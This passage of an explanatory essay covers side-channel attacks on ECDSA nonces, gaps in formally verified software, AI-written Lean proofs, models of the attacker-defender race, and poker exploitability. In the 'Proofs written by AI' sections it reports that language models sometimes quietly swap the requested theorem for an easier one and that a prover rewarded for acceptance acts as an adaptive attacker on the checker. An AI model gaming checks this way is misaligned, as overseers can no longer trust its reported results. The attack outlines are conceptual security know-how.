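*LadderLeak* (Aranha, Novaes and colleagues, 2020) showed that attackers can exploit a far smaller error than a repeated nonce. Several recent versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, let a spying program on the same machine learn the nonce's top bit, though sometimes incorrectly. The program infers the bit by working out which steps the signing code took, using tiny differences in how quickly the machine's cache, its fast short-term memory, responds. According to the paper's abstract (IACR, 2020), earlier techniques could not have exploited so mild a leak.

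| What leaks from each signature | Key size | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same nonce, used twice | any | 2 |
| A handful of leading bits | 256 bits | as few as 32 to 64 |
| The top bit, always right | 163 bits | about 8 million |
| The top bit, wrong 2.7% of the time | 163 bits | about 17 million |
| The top bit, wrong 1% of the time | 192 bits | about 34 billion |

The figure for a handful of bits comes from earlier research cited in *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026), and the last three rows come from Aranha and colleagues' attacks. A server that signs 1,000 times a second produces 17 million signatures in under five hours and 34 billion in about 13 months. The Daily Swig's *Existing attacks refined to attack elliptic curve algorithm* quotes the researchers as saying that a two-bit leak and a fairly modest number of signatures would be enough for the widely used 256-bit curve.

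Small leaks add up because every equation contains the same key, x. Suppose the attacker learns that a nonce's top bit is 0, so k lies in the lower half of its range. He can compute the k that each candidate key implies. About half of the wrong candidates give a k in the upper half, so he can rule them out. Each leaked bit halves the list of possible keys, so about 192 error-free bits would single out a 192-bit key. If 1% of the bits were wrong, he would need about 210.

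So a few hundred signatures already contain enough information. The attacker needs billions because he can't test 2^192 candidate keys one by one. Daniel Bleichenbacher devised a method that avoids this search, and Aranha and colleagues improved it. The attacker scores each candidate by placing its computed nonces on a clock face with q positions and measuring how far their average position lies from the centre, as a fraction of the radius. A wrong candidate scatters the nonces evenly, so the average lies near the centre, and with 1,000 signatures the score is typically about 0.03. With the true key, nearly all the nonces fall in one half, and the score is about 0.62.

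Only one of the 2^192 candidates gets the high score. To avoid searching them all, the attacker adds and subtracts signatures in groups chosen so that their h values nearly cancel. When h is small, z + h × x hardly changes as x changes, so candidates near the true key also score well and he can search a coarse grid. Grouping also weakens the signal, from 0.62 to about 0.15 in groups of four and about 0.0005 in groups of sixteen. With a billion groups, chance alone gives about 0.00003, so 0.0005 stands out, but finding that many groups that nearly cancel takes a huge number of signatures. The attack on the 192-bit curve recovered the top 39 bits of the key this way in about 52 hours on rented cloud computers, and the remaining bits took much less computation.

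A small bias in ECDSA nonces helps an attacker more than the small failure rate of ML-KEM does. Each biased signature leaks a fraction of a bit about the same secret key, and the attacker can collect signatures for as long as the signer uses the key. He learns almost nothing from a successful ML-KEM exchange, so he has to wait for a failure, which will practically never happen.

One remedy is to compute the nonce from the key and the message, so that a poor random number generator does no harm. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* points out that this creates a weakness. The same message always produces the same nonce, so an attacker who measures the device's power use can make it repeat the same secret calculation many times and average out the measurement errors.

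### Compilers and servers with proofs

Engineers can also prove that a program meets its *specification*, an exact statement of what it must do. In *formal verification*, they write the specification and the proof, and a computer checks every step of the proof. The result depends on the specification, the checking tools and the hardware being right. Engineers call everything the proof assumes to be correct the *trusted computing base*.

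*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) compared proved and unproved code under the same tests. A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into machine instructions. The team's tool, Csmith, generated random C programs that each had only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the output. If one compiler's version gave a different result from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the makers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

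One of the 11 compilers tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of it translates correctly. Csmith found six bugs in CompCert's unproved front end, the part that first reads the program, that led to wrong output. In one, the compiled program treated -1 as greater than 1. Two more bugs came from the developers' formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The proof was sound for the processor as described, but not for real PowerPC chips.

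Csmith found no errors in CompCert's proved middle section, though it had found bugs in that section of every other compiler tested. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time looking. By early 2011, CompCert's main developer had extended the proof to some of the buggy code outside that section, and the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong output.

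This is good evidence, though tests on random programs measure average-case performance. The developers of LLVM, an ordinary compiler, fixed dozens of the reported bugs, and version 2.8 then mistranslated only about 2 in a million Csmith programs. On that measure it was nearly as clean as CompCert. But Csmith never generates programs that use text strings, fractional numbers or recursion, and its results are weak evidence of what an attacker could find in LLVM by writing other kinds of programs. By contrast, CompCert's proof covers every program in the part of C that it describes.

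Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked more closely at the parts that proofs leave out in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They studied three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of the same data on several servers. Such systems depend on *protocols*, rules for agreeing on the data when machines crash or messages go missing, and programmers often get these wrong. The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading code and testing.

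| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk) | 11 | A line break inside a client's request made the server run extra commands |
| Specification | 2 | With duplicate filtering switched off, the code still passed the check |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the proving program crashed, the build tool reported that any program had passed |
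| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. The faulty parts were usually a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved parts, had no shim bugs. The same researchers counted 12 protocol bugs among the 555 bugs reported over a year in four mature systems without proofs. They warn against comparing totals, because the systems without proofs are far larger and have many more users, and three verified prototypes are a small sample.

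One of the Verdi crashes shows that proved code can fail. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server tried to list everything it had missed and ran out of stack space, the memory reserved for nested function calls. Coq, the tool Verdi's developers used for their proofs, had generated the list-building function from verified code. The function met its specification, which did not cover memory use.

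Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of protocol bugs to a kind of redundancy. A verified part can contain a bug only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the checker has a matching flaw that lets that mistake through. Each may happen fairly often, but the two should rarely match unless someone is looking for a match.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. Its developers proved that the code behaves exactly as specified. This rules out whole classes of common programming errors, including the *buffer overflow*, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Further proofs cover security properties, such as the absence of information leaks between programs. Not every property holds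 on every type of processor or in every configuration, so a buyer has to check which ones apply to their system.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what the developers take on trust. They assume that the hardware works as described and that nobody has tampered with it. They also assume that the code that starts the machine is correct, and so are the parts written by hand in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions. The version they first verified, in 2009, had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. Another assumption concerns direct memory access, which lets devices such as network cards write to memory without going through the processor.

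The proof also assumes that cache management doesn't affect the kernel's behaviour. LadderLeak worked by timing the cache, so a proof that doesn't model the cache can't rule out that kind of attack.

The list of assumptions behind a proof can get shorter. Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that a faulty C compiler could undermine seL4, because the proof then covered the C code but not the machine instructions compiled from it. The developers have since added an automatic check that the compiled kernel matches the C code, at moderate levels of optimisation. The developers say users no longer have to trust the compiler. Faults may remain in the low-level parts, which people review by hand.

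### Proofs written by AI

The seL4 project needed years of expert work, and that effort is a large part of why most software has no proof. AI systems that write proofs may change this. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a method for verifying cryptographic code already in production use. Tools translate the code from the programming language Rust into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Libraries supply the mathematical definitions that the code should match, and two AI provers fill in the proofs.

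Verified code is also in commercial use. According to a talk from Lean (2026), Amazon's cloud service runs SampCert, which adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy and has more than 12,000 lines of proof. SampCert's developers wrote their own program to turn the proved code into the version that runs, so users must trust that program instead of Lean's compiler.

As AI makes it easier to find flaws in ordinary software, people have begun to test AI-written proofs against AI attackers. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes one such test from April 2026. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files, and had proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of up to a gigabyte gives back the original. The tester removed the proofs and documentation so that the attacker would not know about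 them, then had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, try to break the program.

Claude ran 16 *fuzzers*, programs that alter inputs at random and keep the alterations that reach new parts of the code. In about 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in the proved code. They also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program relies on, and a crash in lean-zip's archive reader, for which nobody had written a proof.

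A 156-byte file with a false size in its header could trigger either fault. The archive reader passed on the size without checking it, and a large enough value exhausted the machine's memory. If the size was near the largest number the machine can hold, the runtime's sum for the buffer size wrapped round to about 23 bytes, and the runtime then read the file into that buffer. The proved theorem could not have prevented this because it covers files that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker sends files made in some other way.

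### Attacks on the assumptions

A proof can close the gap completely within its model, so an attacker does better to look for a weakness in what the proof assumes. For ECDSA, the weak assumption was that the nonce stayed secret, and for lean-zip it was that the runtime was correct.

Users must also trust the proof checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a short, bogus proof of that theorem. The theorem is true, and Anthropic had announced a complete Lean proof of it in 13 million lines. The bug was in every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have fixed it in the next release. It does not show that the long proof is wrong, but it means that acceptance by the older versions was weaker evidence than it seemed, at least where the writer of a proof might have been trying to cheat.

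Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes replace the statement they were asked to prove with an easier one, without showing that the two are equivalent. Lean then correctly confirms a different theorem from the one requested. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues more broadly that formal code can be sloppy. Its example is a computer scientist who believed he had solved a major problem because Lean accepted most of his proof and marked only a few errors. Even a proof that is 99.9% complete may fail to establish the theorem, because a single error can leave it unproved.

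This weakens the redundancy that Fonseca and colleagues described. A coding mistake is unlikely to match a flaw in the checker when both arise by accident. But a prover trained to get its work accepted is rewarded for finding such a match, which makes it an *adaptive attacker*, one that studies the defence in place and adjusts to it.

The defender still gains a great deal, because much less is left to guard. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests aimed only at the specifications, the tools and the few hundred lines where proved code meets unproved code. The tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. One of the three missed bugs was the Verdi crash, caused by a memory limit that no one had written into the specification.

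## Models of the race to find software flaws

Most software has not been proved correct, so defenders search its code for flaws to repair while attackers search it for flaws to exploit. In the best-known models of this race, extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, and helps the defender only once the defender has found at least half of the flaws.

### A million bugs

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson supposed that a large product such as Windows 2000 contained a million bugs, and that a tester needed a billion hours on average to find any particular one. In his example, Paddy works for the IRA and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has to find the same bugs first. He has the Windows source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments,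 which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

If software has a million bugs and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, some bug turns up about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy, who tests for 1,000 hours a year, finds one a year. Anderson's paper gives Brian 100,000 finds a year and a 10% chance of having found Paddy's bug, but these figures are mistaken. In 10,000,000 hours Brian finds about 10,000 bugs, and his chance is 1%. The correction strengthens Anderson's conclusion, because Brian tests for 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy and still almost certainly misses Paddy's bug. After ten years his chance of having found it is just under 10%, and about nine of the ten bugs Paddy has by then still work.

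The share of bugs that a defender has found after D hours, if each takes m hours on average, is

1 - e^(-D/m)

To find 99.9% of the bugs, Brian would need 6.9 billion hours, or about 690 years at his present pace. Paddy would then have to search for about 1,000,000 hours to find each bug that still worked, which is a thousand years of his spare time. An intelligence service with 500 full-time testers could do the same search in one year. In this model, a defence that is 99.9% complete makes attackers search a thousand times longer for each working bug, which stops Paddy but only slows down the intelligence service.

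Anderson considered three ways out for the defender. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs about 100 helpers to find one useful bug a year, but the chance that Brian has already found it is still 1%, because that chance does not depend on the number of bugs. Second, one fix might remove many bugs at once. If half of the dangerous bugs were stack overflows, a kind of memory error, a new compiler might rule them all out, and Paddy would find useful bugs half as often. Third, engineers could make the security-critical part so small that they can find all its bugs, as the makers of seL4 later tried to do. Anderson doubted that software companies would choose this soon, because it makes applications harder to write and a platform depends on its application developers.

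### Bugs that differ in difficulty

Real bugs are not all equally hard to find, and testers find the easy ones first. In a later paper, Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, used models of *reliability growth*, the way software fails less often as people test and repair it. Let E be the rate at which testers come across a particular bug, so that the bug survives t hours of testing with probability e^(-Et). Under certain assumptions, the rate at which the remaining bugs cause failures settles at about

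K/t

where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Bugs that turn up much more often than once in t hours are already gone, and those that turn up much less often hardly matter yet. So at any moment most failures come from bugs that take around t hours to find.

The last gaps take a lot of testing to close. To cut the attacker's rate of finds by a factor of 1,000, the defender has to do 1,000 times as much testing. If all bugs were equally difficult to find, the defender would get the same reduction after testing for 6.9 times as long as it takes to find one particular bug.

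Anderson applied the formula to an old dispute about whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more. If keeping the code secret makes every bug λ times harder to find, it slows attackers and testers by the same factor. The slower testing leaves more bugs in the code, so a search at the original speed would find them λ times as often. The attacker's search is λ times slower, so the two effects cancel and the attacker finds bugs at the rate K/t whether or not the code is public.

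This equality holds only if there are enough bugs for averages to be meaningful, both sides test at random, secrecy hinders them equally, and the vendor fixes what the testers report. Anderson listed ways in which real systems depart from these ideal conditions. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, for example, it may be easy to check the Linux source code for it but much harder to build the tests that would reveal it in Windows. Software that one person has tested until it seems reliable often shows several new bugs as soon as a second person tries it.

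### Why attack gains first and defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more. They counted the *zero-days* an attacker can expect to obtain, meaning vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. Let N be the total number of vulnerabilities, and measure each side's effort, A for the attacker and D for the defender, in units that yield one expected find. The expected number of zero-days is then

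min(N, A) × (N - min(N, D)) / N

The formula multiplies the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds by the share the defender has missed. It assumes that the two sides find vulnerabilities independently, that nobody adds new ones, and that the number each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until none are left.

Paddy and Brian can illustrate the result, although Garfinkel and Dafoe did not use these numbers. Suppose both multiply their yearly effort by s. Paddy then finds about s bugs. Brian has missed a share e^(-0.01s) of them, so Paddy can expect about s × e^(-0.01s) usable bugs.

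| Effort multiplied by (s) | Share of all bugs Brian has found | Bugs Paddy finds | Bugs Paddy can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 10 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 63% | 100 | 36.8 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 1,000 | 0.045 |

Paddy does best at s = 100, when Brian has spent a billion hours, the average time it takes to find one particular bug. Paddy's total then stays above one usable bug until s reaches about 650, when Brian has found 99.85% of all the bugs.

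Garfinkel and Dafoe's own formula peaks at s = 50, with 25 usable bugs, and leaves Paddy with none at s = 100. In their version the defender never finds the same bug twice, so the last bug is as easy to find as the first. The number of usable bugs rises and then falls in both versions, but the effort needed to close the last gaps differs widely.

The rise happens because at low effort each side finds a few bugs in a huge pool, rarely the same ones. The fall happens because the pool is finite, and the defender eventually finds nearly all the bugs in it. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. An army can go round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. The pattern appears when the defender can fully secure any one point, can eventually cover every point, and is safe once every point is secure. Garfinkel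 and Dafoe doubted that missile defence meets these conditions, since interceptors sometimes miss and large numbers of them interfere with each other.

### What moves or removes the peak

Suppose Windows developers add 10,000 bugs a year, as many as Brian removes in his first year. The total stays the same, and Paddy goes on finding about one usable bug a year. If both sides then multiply their effort by s, the total eventually settles at 1,000,000/s. Paddy still finds about one bug a year, because he searches s times harder in a program with s times fewer bugs. The extra effort does help the defender, because Brian takes 100 years on average to find any given bug at s = 1 but only one year at s = 100, so each of Paddy's bugs stays useful for less time. Garfinkel and Dafoe accordingly expect defenders to win in the long run only if they can find a large majority of their vulnerabilities faster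 than new ones appear.

These formulas assume that a bug becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it, but in practice someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. Anderson joked that Brian, the defender, would send so many reports that Microsoft would start filtering out his messages. He also recalled a vendor that spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame for a flaw. If Microsoft could fix only 5,000 bugs a year, multiplying both sides' effort by 1,000 would give Paddy, the attacker, about 995 usable bugs in the first year instead of 0.045. Some defenders may not report the bugs they find. Anderson pointed out that an American intelligence agency with a new Windows flaw could report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and use it against 500 million people in Europe and Japan.

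*Testers who find different bugs.* Suppose Brian's methods will always miss 1% of the bugs that Paddy's methods can find. At s = 1,000, Paddy has about ten usable bugs instead of 0.045, and the number keeps growing as both sides work harder. Overlap helps the defender, as in Lohn's example of two searchers. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that highly optimised tools might overlap more than human testers do in the bugs they find.

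*Bugs that differ in difficulty.* Suppose the bugs are spread evenly over a wide range of difficulty, with as many needing 1,000 to 10,000 hours as needing 10,000 to 100,000. This spread produces Anderson's K/t. The expected number of bugs that an attacker finds in A hours and a defender misses in D hours is then

K × ln(1 + A/D)

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two efforts, so doubling both changes nothing. It must eventually fail in a program with a finite number of bugs, and Garfinkel and Dafoe report that their pattern still holds under diminishing returns to effort. But equal increases in effort could make no difference for a very long stretch before the defender runs out of hard bugs to find.

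### Waiting to see which gaps attackers use

A defender may also leave some gaps open until somebody uses them. In each round of a model called the *iterated weakest link*, the defender chooses which threats to guard against, and the attacker then uses the cheapest route still open. The attacker knows what each route costs, but the defender is uncertain.

Suppose a bank has ten possible routes for fraud and can close each one for $1 million. Only three are cheap enough for thieves to use, but the bank does not know which three. Closing all ten in advance costs $10 million. If the bank waits instead, it loses, say, $1.5 million a year through whichever route the thieves are using and closes that route at the end of the year. After three years it has lost $4.5 million and spent $3 million, which is $2.5 million less than closing all ten in advance, and the thieves have no route left that is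 worth using. Waiting would have cost more if the thieves had taken more than about $2.3 million a year, or if closing a route in a running system had cost twice as much as closing it in advance.

Something similar happened to British banks when chips in payment cards stopped much of the fraud in shops and at British cash machines. Thieves responded by using cloned cards at foreign machines that did not check the chip. They also turned to purchases that did not require the physical card, where losses rose far above the forecasts. Many banks then began issuing devices that check a customer's PIN for online transactions.

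*The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to the time before a product's release, when careful engineering can raise the attacker's costs and reduce the defender's uncertainty. If the bank could identify the three routes before opening, it would spend $3 million plus the cost of identifying them.

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, proved how well a defender can do by reacting to attacks. They represent an organisation as a map of points, such as servers, connected by routes. The attacker follows a path through the map and collects a reward at each point he takes. The defender spreads a fixed budget over the routes, which makes them more expensive for the attacker to use but never closes them. Barth and colleagues measure success by the *return on attack*, the attacker's total reward divided by his total cost.

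In each round the attacker sees how the defender has divided the budget and picks a path, and the defender then learns which routes he used. Barth and colleagues' method gradually shifts money from the routes that attackers leave alone to the ones they use. Moving the whole budget to the last route used would be useless, because the attacker would take another one at no cost. They compared their method with the best fixed defence that could be chosen with advance knowledge of the whole map. For any ε above zero, if the game goes on long enough, the attacker's return against their method is at most 1 + ε times his return against that fixed defence.

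The proof requires that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move the budget without penalty. It therefore applies to proportional losses, such as the theft of credit card numbers, but not to the loss of an army's list of informers, where a single theft does all the damage. The defender must also be able to see how each attack happened, which is difficult when spies stay hidden.

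Speed can also deter an attack. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a game in which the defender commits to a capacity for testing and repair, and the attacker then pays up front for as much searching as he thinks worthwhile. If the defender finds the vulnerability first, the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker finds it first, the defender's loss grows with the time it takes to remove him.

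As a simplified example, suppose a break-in is worth a fixed $100,000 to the attacker, and each $10,000 he commits buys a search that would take 100 days on average to succeed.

| Defender's average time to find and fix the flaw | Attacker's best spending | Chance that the attacker gets there first |
|---|---|---|
| 40 days | $25,000 | 50% |
| 20 days | about $20,700 | 29% |
| 10 days or less | nothing | 0% |

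If the defender takes ten days on average to find and fix the flaw, the attacker can no longer make a profit, although a search might still find it. For a prize of $1 million, the average would need to be one day or less.

### When AI speeds up both sides

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern matters only to defenders who invest. Many firms run old software and have few security staff. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They think a shortage of skilled attackers has kept such firms fairly safe. This protection may disappear, because AI makes each attack cheaper and lets attackers develop exploits (working methods of using a flaw) sooner. In Anderson's example, if Paddy's effort alone grew a thousandfold, he would have about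 990 usable bugs a year. Murphy and Stone argue from surveys and economic reasoning and do not formally model the size of the effect.

Several models from 2026 treat patching as a queue. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) describes a network of connected systems in which new vulnerabilities keep appearing and repair teams have limited capacity. When reports pile up, the teams become worse at deciding what to fix first, and attackers have more unpatched flaws to exploit. In this model, finding flaws faster protects a network only if repair keeps up.

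Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, let each vulnerability wait until defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. In their example, five vulnerabilities arrive per unit of time, defenders can patch at most 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. Yun and colleagues then suppose that AI makes everything four times faster. The backlog stays the same, but attackers now exploit 8.24 per unit of time. If the defenders alone do not speed up, the figure is 13.23. (These figures look too low. If five vulnerabilities arrive and defenders patch at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5 in the long run, and by the same reasoning at least 17.5 when only the defenders stand still.)

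The fourfold rise depends on vulnerabilities also arriving four times as fast. In this model, a vulnerability joins the queue when somebody discovers or creates it, and AI may well speed up both. But if nobody changed a program, there would eventually be no vulnerabilities left to discover in it. If patching and exploitation became four times faster while arrivals stayed at five per unit of time, defenders could patch ten in that time, the queue would usually be short, and attackers would exploit fewer than 0.1.

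Yun and colleagues also compared their model with records of more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Very long patching delays were much more common than they would be if every open flaw had a constant chance of repair. In a simulation based on these records, adjusting the patching effort over time cut the average number of open vulnerabilities by more than 90% without increasing the overall budget.

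Some of the same researchers reached a more alarming result in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), which models vulnerabilities that attract a growing number of attackers. Each active attacker draws in others at a rate λ, and exploits the flaw and leaves at a rate θ, so the number of attackers grows at the rate κ = λ - θ. The defender discovers each flaw at a rate δ and then patches flaws one at a time, with more capacity than new flaws require. The expected number of exploits per vulnerability is finite only if both δ and the spare patching capacity are larger than κ. Otherwise the number of attackers grows at least as fast as the probability that the flaw is still open falls, and a few long-lived flaws make the average infinite.

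In their example, doubling the speed of both sides turns a finite average into an infinite one. They keep θ fixed, but AI would probably also help attackers finish sooner. The last column below uses their formula with θ doubled.

| | Before AI | Both sides doubled, θ fixed | Both sides doubled, θ doubled too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the attacker crowd (κ) | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Defender's discovery rate (δ) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
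| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per vulnerability | 34 | no limit | 6.6 |

The same doubling can therefore be a disaster or a large improvement, depending on an assumption that nobody has checked. The average is also infinite only if the crowd of attackers can grow for ever. It stays finite in a version analysed by Cosandal and colleagues, in which attackers lose interest over time. A more robust result is that a defender with a fixed budget does best by keeping the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity, because the slower of the two sets the limit.

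### Finding out which side of the peak a system is on

If all bugs are equally hard to find and no new code is added, the peak comes when the defender has spent as many hours searching as it takes, on average, to find one particular bug. Researchers can estimate that average from the *rediscovery rate*, the share of vulnerabilities found by one party that another finds independently within a stated time. If defenders rediscover 10% of attackers' bugs within a year, an unchanged program reaches the peak after about nine and a half years of searching at that pace. If they rediscover 50%, it takes about a year and a half.

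Researchers would need other measurements to tell whether the peak exists at all. They would have to compare the number of vulnerabilities that new code adds each year with the number that defenders remove, and check whether testers find fewer serious bugs per hour over the years, as they should if the pool is running out. They would also need to measure patching delays up to the moment when users install the fix, with as much attention to the slowest cases as to the average. Finally, they would have to compare the kinds of flaws that attackers use with the kinds that defenders' tools find, since the rediscovery rate could be high for ordinary bugs even if defenders never see some other class.

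The attackers' effort is the hardest quantity to measure. A defender can count its own testing hours, but it sees the attackers' work only when an attack is discovered. An attacker who is saving a zero-day for later leaves no trace in the records.

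## Experiments with poker and Go programs

Field records rarely show how hard attackers tried, but researchers can measure that effort when they build the attacker themselves, as they have done against programs that play poker and Go. Some of these programs beat nearly every ordinary opponent but lose heavily to one designed to beat them. But one poker strategy is so close to perfect that even a perfect opponent could not prove in a lifetime of play that it has a flaw.

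### Why games make a clean test

The rules of a game define every legal move, so an attacker can't use a move that the defender didn't know was possible. The rules also fix the payoff, in chips or in wins. Researchers can copy a program, stop the copy from learning, and let an attacker practise against it for millions of games while they count every failure and hour of computing time.

Two-player poker and Go are zero-sum, so the ε bound from game theory applies. Poker players swap seats after every hand, so neither has a lasting advantage and the value of the game is zero. A poker strategy's exploitability is therefore the average amount that a best response wins from it per hand. Two perfect Go players who took turns with the black stones would each win half their games. If an attacker wins 97% of games against a Go program, the program's exploitability is therefore at least 47 percentage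 points.

### A poker strategy within a thousandth of a bet

In two-player Texas hold'em, one player starts each hand by putting in a fixed bet, the *big blind*, and the other puts in half as much. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up over four betting rounds. In the *limit* version, the rules fix the size of every bet, so a player never has more than three choices. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, estimate that this game has about 10^14 decision points. In the *no-limit* version, a player may bet any number of chips, which raises the number of decision points above 10^160.

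Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) all but solved the limit version in *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved*. Their program, Cepheus, used a form of *counterfactual regret minimisation*, in which the program plays against itself repeatedly. At each decision it calculates how much better every alternative would have done, and then chooses the better alternatives more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies it has used approaches an equilibrium. The computation took more than 900 processor-years, and the finished strategy fills 11 terabytes.

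The limit game is small enough for researchers to calculate a complete best response to any strategy. A best response to Cepheus wins just under one thousandth of a big blind per hand.

Bowling and colleagues thought this gap immaterial. They imagined a player who knows the strategy, never makes a mistake, and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. This player would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, which is about $2 an hour at a table with a $10 big blind. But luck would typically shift the total by about 39,000 big blinds in either direction, so the player would still have a 6% chance of being behind. The researchers called the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of such play could not reliably show, at the usual 95% standard of confidence, that the strategy was imperfect.

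A player who always folds loses one big blind in one seat and half in the other, an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. On a scale from always folding (0%) to perfect play (100%), Cepheus reaches about 99.87%, close to the 99.9% defence in the opening question. No opponent can win faster on average than the ε bound allows, however long it searches.

### How to approximate a best response

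Lisý and Bowling wrote in 2016 that nobody could yet calculate a full best response in the no-limit game. Developers therefore judged their programs by tournament results. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, every match between the top three programs was decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

All three programs used the same basic design. The developers made a smaller version of the game by grouping similar hands together (*card abstraction*) and allowing only a few bet sizes (*betting abstraction*). They then found a near-equilibrium for the small game. During play, each program translated the real situation into the nearest one in the small game.

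To test such programs, Lisý and Bowling devised an attacker called *local best response*. It has access to the program's strategy, meaning how often the program would take each action with each possible pair of private cards. At each turn it does the following:

1. It works out which cards the program may hold. There are 1,326 possible pairs, and the attacker begins by treating all those that don't conflict with its own cards as equally likely. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each pair by how often the program takes that action with that pair, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose 20% of the program's possible hands are strong and 80% are weak, and that it always raises with strong hands and raises a quarter of the time with weak ones. After a raise, strong and weak hands are equally likely.
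2. It estimates its chance of winning by running through every combination of shared cards that could still appear.
3. It calculates the expected gain from each move, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards. Folding counts as zero.
4. It makes the move with the highest expected gain, or folds if no other move is worth more than zero.

The third step uses two formulas. Let P be the chips in the pot, c the cost of calling, and w the attacker's chance of winning. Calling is worth

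wP - (1 - w)c

If the attacker raises by a chips, the program folds with probability f. Let w' be the attacker's chance of winning against the hands with which the program stays in. Raising is then worth

fP + (1 - f) × [w'(P + a) - (1 - w')(c + a)]

For example, suppose the pot holds 10 chips, the attacker can check (stay in without betting), and the attacker has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 4 chips. A bet of 10 would make the program fold 70% of the time, and the attacker would win only 20% of the time when the program called. The bet is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0.2 × 20 - 0.8 × 10), or 5.8 chips. So the attacker bets, and profits because the program folds too often.

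### Why the result is only a lower bound

Local best response always plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would, and its winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. (Lisý and Bowling reduced the luck of the cards by playing many hands.)

To see how low the bound can be, Lisý and Bowling tried local best response on a player who always calls. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the best response is to wait until all the cards are dealt and then bet everything with the better half of hands. It wins three quarters of those bets and loses one quarter, for an average of 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as it was more likely than not to win, and later cards sometimes left it with the losing hand. When it had to check or call for the first two rounds, it won 49.

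The other test involved a program that used no card abstraction but knew only a few bet sizes. Local best response, which takes little computation, lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand to it when limited to the same bets. A true best response with those bets would have won 90, so anyone who ran only local best response would have missed the weakness. When Lisý and Bowling gave local best response 56 bets to choose from, it won 2,403 thousandths per hand, because the program handled unfamiliar bet sizes badly.

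### Tournament players that lose more than a player who always folds

Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs, including the two that came second and third in 2016. The table gives the most that local best response won against each program, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Strategy | Loss per hand |
|---|---|
| Always fold | 750 |
| Act1 (third in 2016) | at least about 3,300 |
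| Slumbot (second in 2016) | at least about 4,000 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | at least about 4,800 |
| Hyperborean 2013 | at least about 5,100 |

So a program that had lost to its main rivals by less than two hundredths of a big blind per hand could lose more than three big blinds per hand to an attacker designed to beat it. Against their worst-case opponents, all four programs would have lost at most a quarter as much by folding every hand. The tournament and local best response also ranked the programs differently. Slumbot beat Act1 in direct play but lost more than Act1 did to local best response.

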